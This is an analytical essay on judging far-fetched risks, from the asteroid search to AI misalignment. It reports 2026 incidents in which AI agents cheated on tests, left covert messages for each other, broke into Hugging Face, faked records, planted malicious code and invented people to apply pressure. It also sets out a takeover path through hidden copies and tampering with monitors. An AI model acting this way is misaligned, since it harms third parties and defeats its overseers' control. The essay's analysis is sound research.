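The public heard about the danger in 1989, when a small asteroid passed the Earth and NASA issued an exaggerated press release about a near miss. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff that June. The following year a House committee told NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. Its reasoning was much like Sandberg's: a large impact was extremely unlikely, but the consequences would be so great that it was prudent to find out more. *The Spaceguard Survey*, NASA's record of the first workshop's report, repeats the argument and puts a comprehensive search before any attempt at defence.

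Morrison chaired that workshop, which reported in 1992. It proposed six telescopes that would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, or roughly $300 million over 25 years.

The workshop on asteroid deflection, held at Los Alamos, was a public relations disaster. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, attended with veterans of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The organisers kept out journalists, who suspected that weapons scientists wanted a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. They had some grounds for suspicion, since one analysis circulated beforehand described very small asteroids as a great danger. Such asteroids burn up in the atmosphere, but they were targets that suited missile defence technology. Teller also wanted to deflect a real asteroid with a bomb as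 practice.

This was when the giggle factor did the most harm. Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about impacts. NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press release, and the roughly $1.5 million it had reportedly found for searches shrank to less than $500,000. Another cause, besides ridicule, was that Wesley Huntress, the NASA official responsible, saw the searches as competing with the basic science he preferred. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled that ten years earlier there had been very little support outside the House committee.

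In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, leaving black spots as large as the Earth that people could see through telescopes in their back gardens. Congress asked for a new search plan before the last fragment had hit. Shoemaker's committee produced a much cheaper one, at about $60 million. NASA passed it to Congress in 1995 but recommended against starting because money was short. It was 1998 before NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of kilometre-wide asteroids within ten years. That year there was also a false alarm about an asteroid, a critical congressional hearing and two Hollywood films about impacts.

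In Agar and Vilaça's terms, the films, including *Armageddon*, were an extrinsic cause of concern, since they contained no evidence about asteroids. The comet was partly extrinsic too. It showed what an impact could do to a planet, but objects hit Jupiter at least a thousand times more often than they hit the Earth, and astronomers' estimates of the rate for the Earth had barely changed in decades. So the evidence had been good enough to justify the money years before it came, and vivid pictures were much of what persuaded people.

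### How big the danger was

*The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998) gave the House subcommittee figures from the 1994 *Nature* paper. An American's chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact was about 1 in 20,000, the same as in an airliner crash. It was higher than the chance of dying in a flood (1 in 30,000) and far lower than in a car accident (1 in 100).

*Impact lethality and risks in today's world* puts the yearly chance of an impact big enough to threaten civilisation at about 1 in several hundred thousand, and suggests that such an impact might kill a quarter of humanity. If we take the yearly chance as 1 in 300,000, one person's yearly risk of dying in such an impact is roughly 1/300,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 1.2 million. Over a 70-year life, that adds up to about 1 in 17,000.

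The comparison with flying can mislead, since airliners crash every year. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, pointed out that in almost every lifetime the number of deaths from impacts will be close to zero, so an average per year means little to most people. They want to know when and where the next asteroid will hit, which astronomers can work out by finding each asteroid and calculating its orbit, but not by making the statistics more precise.

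Very little of this risk was existential in the narrow sense of extinction. Chapman told Congress that an impact large enough to cause mass extinction had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the 21st century, and called it nothing to worry about. The case for the search rested on smaller asteroids, about a mile wide, which might kill billions by ruining a year's harvests and perhaps bring down modern civilisation. An applicant who cites asteroids as a precedent for funding extinction research should mention this.

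### What the search found

When Chapman testified, astronomers had found about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids wider than a kilometre, or 12%. Five or six years later they had found nearly 60% of an estimated 1,100. NASA provided about $3 million a year for the search, which also had voluntary help and the use of Air Force telescopes. In 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had found more than 90%, or 911 of an estimated 981.

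The estimated total fell by half as the search went on. The 245 asteroids known in 1998 were about a quarter of the total estimated in 2011, roughly twice the share Chapman had reported. Researchers therefore reduced the apparent danger both by checking individual asteroids and by finding that there were fewer than they had estimated.

Morrison reported in 2005 that none of the asteroids astronomers had found was going to hit the Earth in the next several centuries. He considered the search already complete for asteroids about five kilometres wide, which may be near the size needed to cause an extinction. He warned that the search could not rule out a large comet, and that astronomers had found less than 1% of the smaller asteroids, which could still destroy a city or a region.

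Most of the benefit of searching for large asteroids was reassurance. The search hasn't saved anyone, because the asteroids that astronomers found were going to miss Earth anyway. But before the search, astronomers couldn't rule out that one was on course to hit, and decades of warning would have given people a good chance of deflecting it. Afterwards, governments had much less reason to pay for rockets on standby. In 2022, NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid, changing its orbit around a larger one.

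Searching for asteroids took money for telescopes and also led to a false alarm. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and colleagues showed within about a day that it could not. The data to rule it out had been on the internet for more than two months, but the few part-time researchers hadn't examined them. Chapman blamed the mistake on a shortage of people to check orbits, which is an argument for spending slightly more on a search once it has started.

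Carl Sagan raised a more serious objection: a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and he worried that a "madman" might someday use it. He also wondered whether astronomers should avoid looking for asteroids, in case the military reacted dangerously to a discovery. The deflection research of the 1990s didn't get far enough to test his fear, but a reviewer should still ask of any proposal whether the work could make the danger worse.

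### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The response to asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how far the subject had come since Quayle. Astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide and could have devastated a city, but not a civilisation. According to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026), its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) records that the asteroid prompted the first threat notice from the international asteroid warning network. By the end of February 2025, astronomers had ruled out a collision with the Earth.

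When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth narrowly, the calculated chance of impact usually rises before it vanishes, so a chance that climbs to 3.1% and then disappears need not mean the astronomers were incompetent. At first they know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a long strip of space that includes the Earth. New observations shorten the strip. As long as the Earth is still inside, it takes up a growing share of the strip, and the calculated chance goes up. Once the Earth lies outside the strip, the chance drops to practically nothing.

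That left a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Most people expected to wait until 2028 to find out, because the asteroid had become too faint to see. Astronomers worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might just detect it on two occasions in February 2026. ESA coordinated the work with the telescope's team and NASA, which thirty years earlier had been reluctant to print a report on asteroids. The observations showed that the asteroid would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reported the result in May.

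### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 Teller raised a worrying possibility with a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley who were thinking about nuclear weapons. An atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the fire could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Robert Oppenheimer saw atmospheric ignition as a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski then did more careful calculations at Los Alamos.

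Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument against a bomb igniting the atmosphere in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a number, they used a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than seemed likely. The losses still exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at higher temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could reach them, and another kind of energy loss would take over if the fireball grew large enough.

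Even so, the three physicists recommended further work because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. In 1979 two other physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. The sea would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the reaction.

The early work on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere took a few physicists only some of their time, and it let the bomb project go ahead without that worry. People laughed about this risk too. Before the test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, and Bethe was still laughing about the idea in 1991. Their laughter was good evidence against the risk because they understood the physics and colleagues had already done the calculation. Oppenheimer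 did not laugh in 1942, when he had no such grounds for dismissing the idea.

Compton never saw the calculations, according to Bethe, and went on worrying. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that he had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts have three in a million, which is nine times as high, and Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all. The people who had done the physics had settled the question to their own satisfaction, but they hadn't managed to settle it for the man in charge. (Outsiders later raised similar fears about particle colliders.)

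### Two threats that deserved little worry

In May 1910 the Earth was due to pass through the tail of Halley's comet. The French astronomer Camille Flammarion had written about this in the *New York Herald* the previous November. According to Distillations' *The Comet Panic of 1910, Revisited*, he explained that the tail was very thin and would almost certainly have no effect, then imagined the human race choking, or dying of delirium from too much oxygen. In February astronomers at the Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the tail. Flammarion told a reporter that the gas could in theory end all life on the planet.

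Accounts differ on how far he believed this. Distillations says he was musing aloud and didn't call it likely, while Readex, a publisher of digitised newspapers, says he stood by his alarm in April although other scientists disagreed. The *New York Times* printed the other astronomers' objections under the headline "Comet's Poisonous Tail". Some German farmers didn't plant their crops, salesmen sold comet pills, and people in at least four countries attributed suicides to the panic. A 15-year-old boy drew a tomb and a comet deep in a Puerto Rican cave, where his family had probably gone to hide.

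The press doesn't always laugh at strange dangers, and in 1910 newspapers made the comet seem far more serious than it was. The people who dismissed the threat were right, and those who knew why could explain it in a sentence. Astronomers already knew that the comet's tail was too thin to contain enough poison to hurt anybody, so no one needed to fund a study.

Grey goo took longer to deal with. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined factories made of molecule-sized machines, some of which could copy themselves. He warned that if such a machine escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, its copies might multiply until they had consumed every living thing. People called the result grey goo. Novelists and headline writers picked up the name, and many chemists thought the idea absurd.

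The main studies came from people who took molecular machines seriously. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much heat the machines would give off as they copied themselves. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume all living things, and faster ones would give off more heat, so people could detect them sooner. Drexler changed his emphasis in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. They thought someone could still build one deliberately, but that it would be very difficult and bring little benefit. They wanted governments to ban such machines but considered new weapons a more pressing problem. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

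Drexler and Phoenix showed that engineers had no reason to make anything like grey goo, though not that it was impossible. Drexler's critics can fairly say that they had been right not to worry, but the finding is useful to engineers who haven't yet chosen a design.

### What a handful of remembered cases can prove

People seeking money to study AI usually cite asteroids as a precedent. Agar and Vilaça, who think people may worry too much about superintelligence, cite Halley's comet instead. They suggest that superintelligence, like the comet, may become less frightening once people understand the physics better. They may be right, but astronomers in 1910 already knew the relevant fact about the comet's tail, and nobody knows a comparable fact about superintelligence. Each side can find a precedent that suits it, which is a good reason to give neither much weight.

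We hear about only some of the far-fetched threats that people have proposed, and the real ones are more likely to be retold. Suppose that people have proposed 1,000 such threats and that 10 were real. Writers retell 8 of the real ones, because it is satisfying when an outsider turns out to be right. They retell only 12 of the 990 false ones, mostly for amusing details such as the comet pills. A reader who knows only these 20 stories will think that 40% of far-fetched threats are real, when the true figure is 1%. I invented these numbers, but whenever writers retell a larger share of the real cases than of the false ones, far-fetched threats will seem more likely to be real than they are.

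The historical record is also biased because nobody would have been left to record a threat that killed everyone. So the fact that people survived every danger on record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The asteroid story also fits poorly with the legend of the mocked outsider. Watson, Baldwin and Öpik were respected scientists, and the worst ridicule came around 1992, when there was already good evidence for the idea. A fair test of whether ridicule is a good guide to which threats are real would start from a list written before anyone knew the outcomes and follow up every threat on it, including the unremarkable ones. The Cambridge project's 2012 list might eventually serve, though it is short and it is still too early to use it.

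Four cases are too few for a funder to estimate how often strange warnings come true, but they are better evidence of how such studies go. In the two cases where physicists or astronomers knew the relevant science, they could rule out a false alarm quickly and at almost no cost. The asteroid search took longer, but it cost only a few million dollars a year and produced a useful answer.

### Where asteroids and AI differ

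Asteroid researchers had two advantages that AI researchers lack. They could estimate how often impacts happen by counting craters and telescope sightings, whereas there is no record of past machine takeovers from which to estimate a rate. They also knew roughly how many large asteroids there were, so they could say what share of the work remained. AI researchers have no full list of the ways a system might go wrong, so they can't say what share they have identified.

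Asteroids also don't respond to us, and once astronomers have a good orbit for one, they can usually predict its path for a century or more. But developers keep training new AI systems, so a finding that one is safe may not apply to its successor. A capable system might also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. And companies make money by building AI, an incentive that the asteroid threat didn't involve.

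The atmospheric ignition case is closer to AI in one way, because the people who might have caused the disaster were the ones who had to rule it out, with no earlier disasters to count. They could do so because they understood how nuclei repel each other well enough to assume the worst about everything else and still get a safe answer. AI researchers don't yet have a theory that lets them do this for a system's goals. Grey goo may be a better guide to what they can hope for, because Drexler and Phoenix found a way to build the useful machines without the dangerous ones, though they didn't work out the odds of a disaster.

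## Stating the claim and checking that it has a mechanism

Sandberg collected several headlines in his Practical Ethics post, including "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk". Nobody can check whether this headline is true, because it doesn't make a claim. To turn it into a claim, a reviewer has to ask which system would be dangerous, what harm it would do, through what chain of causes, and what would count against that account.

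For the Cambridge project, the system might be a future AI, with or without a robot body, that plans and acts over long periods and does most mental work better than people. The harm would be human extinction, or the permanent loss of any human say over the future. It would happen if developers gave the system a goal that wasn't quite what they meant, the system gathered the means to pursue that goal, and people couldn't stop it. The claim would look much weaker if developers learned to check reliably what goal a system is pursuing, or if systems accepted correction more readily as they became more capable.

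Sandberg thought demons were too improbable to study, but many people would say the same about thinking machines, so a reviewer needs another way to tell the two apart, such as comparing the chain of causes in each. In the demon story, a sorcerer recites a spell, a demon appears, and the demon kills everyone. Anyone can try the spell, but when no demon appears, the demonologist says that the spell was mispronounced or that the demon was unwilling. No result counts against any step, and nothing we know about the world explains why one step would lead to the next.

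The AI story also has steps that nobody can test yet, such as whether a superintelligence could defeat us. But other steps concern how AI systems behave when something blocks their goal. Researchers can already test that on existing systems, and the results may not be what they hoped for. The story may still be false, but research could help show that it is.

### The misalignment argument in five premises

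Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning behind the misalignment story. Slightly rearranged, it has five premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are far better than humans at planning, persuasion and most other mental work.
2. It is hard to specify goals for such systems, so some of them will pursue goals that their makers didn't intend.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to gain resources.
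4. A system with the wrong goal may therefore resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.
5. Such a system could prevail over the people trying to stop it.

If all five are true, a misaligned system could permanently take control from humanity or wipe it out.

The premise about running and resources is called *instrumental convergence*. A final goal is what a system ultimately aims at, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. A system that makes paperclips can't make more once somebody switches it off. The same goes for a system that cures diseases, so both have a reason to stay on. They have similar reasons to acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their final goals unchanged.

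Swoboda and colleagues also include an *intelligence explosion*, which I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In this scenario, a system that can improve itself gets better at doing so and soon becomes far more capable than people. The five premises don't require this. Ordinary engineering might produce equally capable systems over twenty years, though that would give people longer to notice a problem. An applicant who relies on a sudden jump has added a premise and should defend it.

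Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objects that all doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of assumptions, any of which could be false. He is right that a critic needs to refute only one premise. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes him in *AI Risk Skepticism* but complains, as Nielsen does, that sceptics often dismiss the whole subject after rejecting one route to disaster. Yampolskiy is hardly neutral and calls some of his opponents "deniers", but his list of their objections is useful to a reviewer. It separates objections about priorities, such as "something else is more important", from technical objections, such as "we can always just turn it off", which are the only ones that give a reason to doubt the mechanism.

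### AI agents that went beyond their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, but some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

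OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents then found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

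METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. People at first misunderstood the agents' motive. In July Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test and may not even have considered this cheating. METR also found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI quotes others that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

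The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a smaller case that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, for which AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

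Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence. AISI adds that faulty instructions sometimes implied that the task had no permitted solution, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents believed they were dealing with real people. But OpenAI reports that the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack, and AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

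Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name fits because genies in stories grant wishes exactly as worded.

### How far the evidence supports each premise

Both incidents support the premise that people will build very capable systems, at least for hacking. The Hugging Face agents found and combined security flaws that nobody had known about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's next model did substantially better than a comparison model on the easy, medium and hard levels of a hacking test, though neither solved any challenge at the top level. The premise also requires skills well beyond hacking, such as running a copper mine or winning over a parliament, and a system could be very good at hacking without having them.

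The best-supported mechanism is the difficulty of specifying goals. OpenAI blames the breach partly on *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In an older example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. So there is evidence of a cause as well as of the bad behaviour, though OpenAI says only that this cause may have contributed to the breach.

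Other evidence, however, suggests that developers can remove at least some bad behaviour once they know about it. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that model is also significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

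Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who investigated the breach, doubts that the cause is gone. The AI publication Transformer quotes him as saying that such a sudden improvement looks like "whack-a-mole", with developers suppressing particular behaviours one at a time. In AISI's simulation of the summer's incidents, Astra again wrote malicious code and created fake identities. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* puts the rate of malicious actions at up to 12% when it was unclear whether the agent could use the internet. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

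The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. Some of the Hugging Face agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which matches the premise's prediction about resources. They were much less attached to continuing to run. Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. A defender of the premise can reply that an agent's sacrifice still serves its goal if other agents share that goal. That reply is fair, but if both self-preservation and self-sacrifice fit the premise, an applicant should say what behaviour would not fit it.

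The evidence that systems resist correction is weaker. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own action records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records. In AISI's worst case, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone challenged it in public. Hiding actions can help an agent avoid correction, but neither case involved an agent resisting shutdown. AISI's agents didn't try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's systems, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

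In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the shared service, which happened to wipe an earlier message board, and agents soon built a new one. This was probably less like resistance than it looks, because according to METR, OpenAI had only just launched the agents that built the new board. They probably had the same problem as the earlier agents and found a similar solution.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes earlier tests for a different kind of resistance. AISI used four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though some models often refused to do the work. These results are better evidence against resistance than the two incidents are for it, because AISI designed the tests to detect it.

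The incidents provide very little evidence about whether a system could prevail over people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. The break-in was serious, but people stopped it. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

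Cotra suggests how agents like these might get from a break-in to a takeover. They would secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company, tamper with the systems meant to find them, and recruit later, more capable models. The company would hand more and more of its work to them, until they controlled how it developed AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the agents too. To her, the incident feels more than halfway to a takeover.

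Her story is easier to examine than most because it names its steps, and a company could look for hidden copies now. But the later steps are supported only by argument. One commenter wondered whether the agents were "rogue" at all or were only trying very hard to finish a task. The misalignment argument doesn't depend on machines hating people, so this possibility doesn't count against it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some questions from METR whose answers would tell us more: whether particular training runs cause such behaviour, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

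### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Philosophers have attacked the argument on grounds that don't depend on any test. The argument usually relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the thesis were false, you might hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that covering the Earth in paperclips is stupid.

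Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end, while the claim that AI will escape our control is about general intelligence, which covers more. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. A system with general intelligence could think about whether its goal was worth pursuing, and might then drop it.

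In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that he can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He sees no reason why the system couldn't have ethical thoughts, but those thoughts needn't change what it does. A good poker player may know that an opponent needs the money more and still play to win.

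Some of the Hugging Face agents behaved much as Häggström would expect. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. The agents that refused to join had much the same thought and acted on it. So a system can have the right ethical thought and either act on it or not, and we can predict which only from evidence about that particular system.

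Häggström's reply saves the argument's logic but doesn't show that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the thesis as only a theoretical possibility, then use it as though it made hostile AI probable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, that almost any combination is possible in some environment. The weak version is easy to accept, but it doesn't show which goals today's training methods tend to produce, which is what a funder needs to know.

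*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that intelligence can be separated from values. It argues that organisms evolved to learn what they needed to know to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built in, and it calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It may well be right about organisms, but an animal with built-in values can still be dangerous to people, as a tiger is.

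### Whether people would stop it in time

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues call this the *Checkpoints for Intervention* argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and lose the ability to shut it down. They could step in at any of these points.

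Much of this comes from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by three academics and a Google vice-president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues). The essay points out that AI can't maintain itself, because it needs people to mine metals, make chips, lay cables and run power stations. A superintelligence would presumably realise this and want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only once machines did all those jobs, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software.

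This is a good objection to any story in which an AI kills everyone next year. It works less well against later dates, because a system that needed people for now could wait. It also does little to rule out a permanent loss of human control, because a system could depend entirely on people and still control them, as dairy farmers do with their cows.

Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on checkpoints once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone could switch it off. They infer most of these powers from defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms humans at almost everything. A critic can accept the definition and still ask how trading shares would get the ore out of the ground. An applicant should be able to answer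 without just repeating that the system is clever.

They find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop. The Hugging Face breach was a small test of whether people notice. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet, but this made no difference. The people in charge of the security response in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

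As evidence on whether AI laboratories would stop, Swoboda and colleagues mention that none joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Since then, OpenAI has responded to the breach by pausing one kind of training for models it meant to release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. But it is much easier to get one company to stop after its own accident than to get all of them to stop before any has had one.

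Richards and colleagues say that some research on extinction from AI is worthwhile, but they object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their argument gives a reason to fund a little of this research, since people can use a checkpoint only if somebody has worked out how to tell when they have reached it.

### Whether fixing human failings would be enough

The *Argument from Human Frailty* starts from the claim that AI threatens our existence only when combined with human failings such as carelessness, greed and believing the hype. We can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway. So we have little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

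The 2026 incidents fit this argument rather well, because you can see what was wrong with both decisions without a theory of superintelligence. OpenAI ran its tests without the protections it gives customers, and AISI admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but reject the conclusion. They imagine researchers who don't know about one another and each do reasonable work, but whose results are dangerous only in combination. A defender of the argument can call this poor coordination, which is also a human failing. But if every accident counts as a human failing, the argument amounts to advice to prevent accidents by not making mistakes. To make it useful, the defender has to say which mistakes matter, and finding that out may mean studying the extreme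 scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, particularly if humanity gets only one chance.

The breach is an example of this. OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. Forgetting to turn the monitors on was an ordinary human mistake, but they existed only because somebody had taken the idea of misbehaving agents seriously enough to build them.

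### The pass mark

To pass this step, an applicant must name the system and the harm, and describe a chain of causes from one to the other with no link already known to be false. The applicant must support each link with some evidence or a reasoned argument and name at least one possible finding that would count against the claim, but doesn't have to show that the disaster is likely. The 1910 comet scare fails because astronomers already knew that the comet's tail was harmless, and demon summoning fails because no finding could count against it.

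The misalignment argument passes this check. There is good evidence that goals are hard to specify, and some evidence that agents gather resources and hide what they have done. The idea that a system could prevail over humanity still rests almost entirely on argument, so a proposal that depends on it should devote more pages to that idea than to the Hugging Face breach.

You can usually spot a vague claim by asking for details. "Advanced AI could escape human control, with catastrophic consequences" doesn't specify which AI, whose control or what consequences, and the sentence would work just as well with "biotechnology" in place of "AI". Another bad sign is when defenders of a claim give the hypothetical system a new power each time someone raises an objection.

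An applicant might instead write that an agent working inside an AI company for several weeks could keep a hidden copy of itself running on the company's computers. Researchers would plant such copies and count how many the company's monitoring detected. If the monitoring detected nearly all of them, even when the agents were trying to hide them, that would count against the claim. Someone who dismisses a risk by saying that people would just turn the machine off should likewise be able to say who would do it and how they would know when to do it.

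## Estimating the probability and the chance that the estimate is wrong

A claim can have a plausible mechanism and still be very unlikely. People who defend research on extinction from AI often argue, as others do for asteroid searches, that even a tiny chance of an enormous disaster justifies a modest budget. But many AI researchers don't think the chance is tiny. When asked, they typically say 5% or 10%, and a doctor who saw a 5% chance of cancer would order a biopsy. If those estimates are roughly right, the case for research doesn't have to rest on a tiny probability, but it is hard to tell whether they are.

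### What AI researchers answer

Many of the estimates in circulation come from AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. In one version of a question, they asked how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

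AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

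The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median would be 10% and the mean 18.2%, much like those in the real survey. Only one of the five thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster, so a headline attributing that view to all of them would be wrong about the other four.

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a small share of people change their minds. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in 2024.

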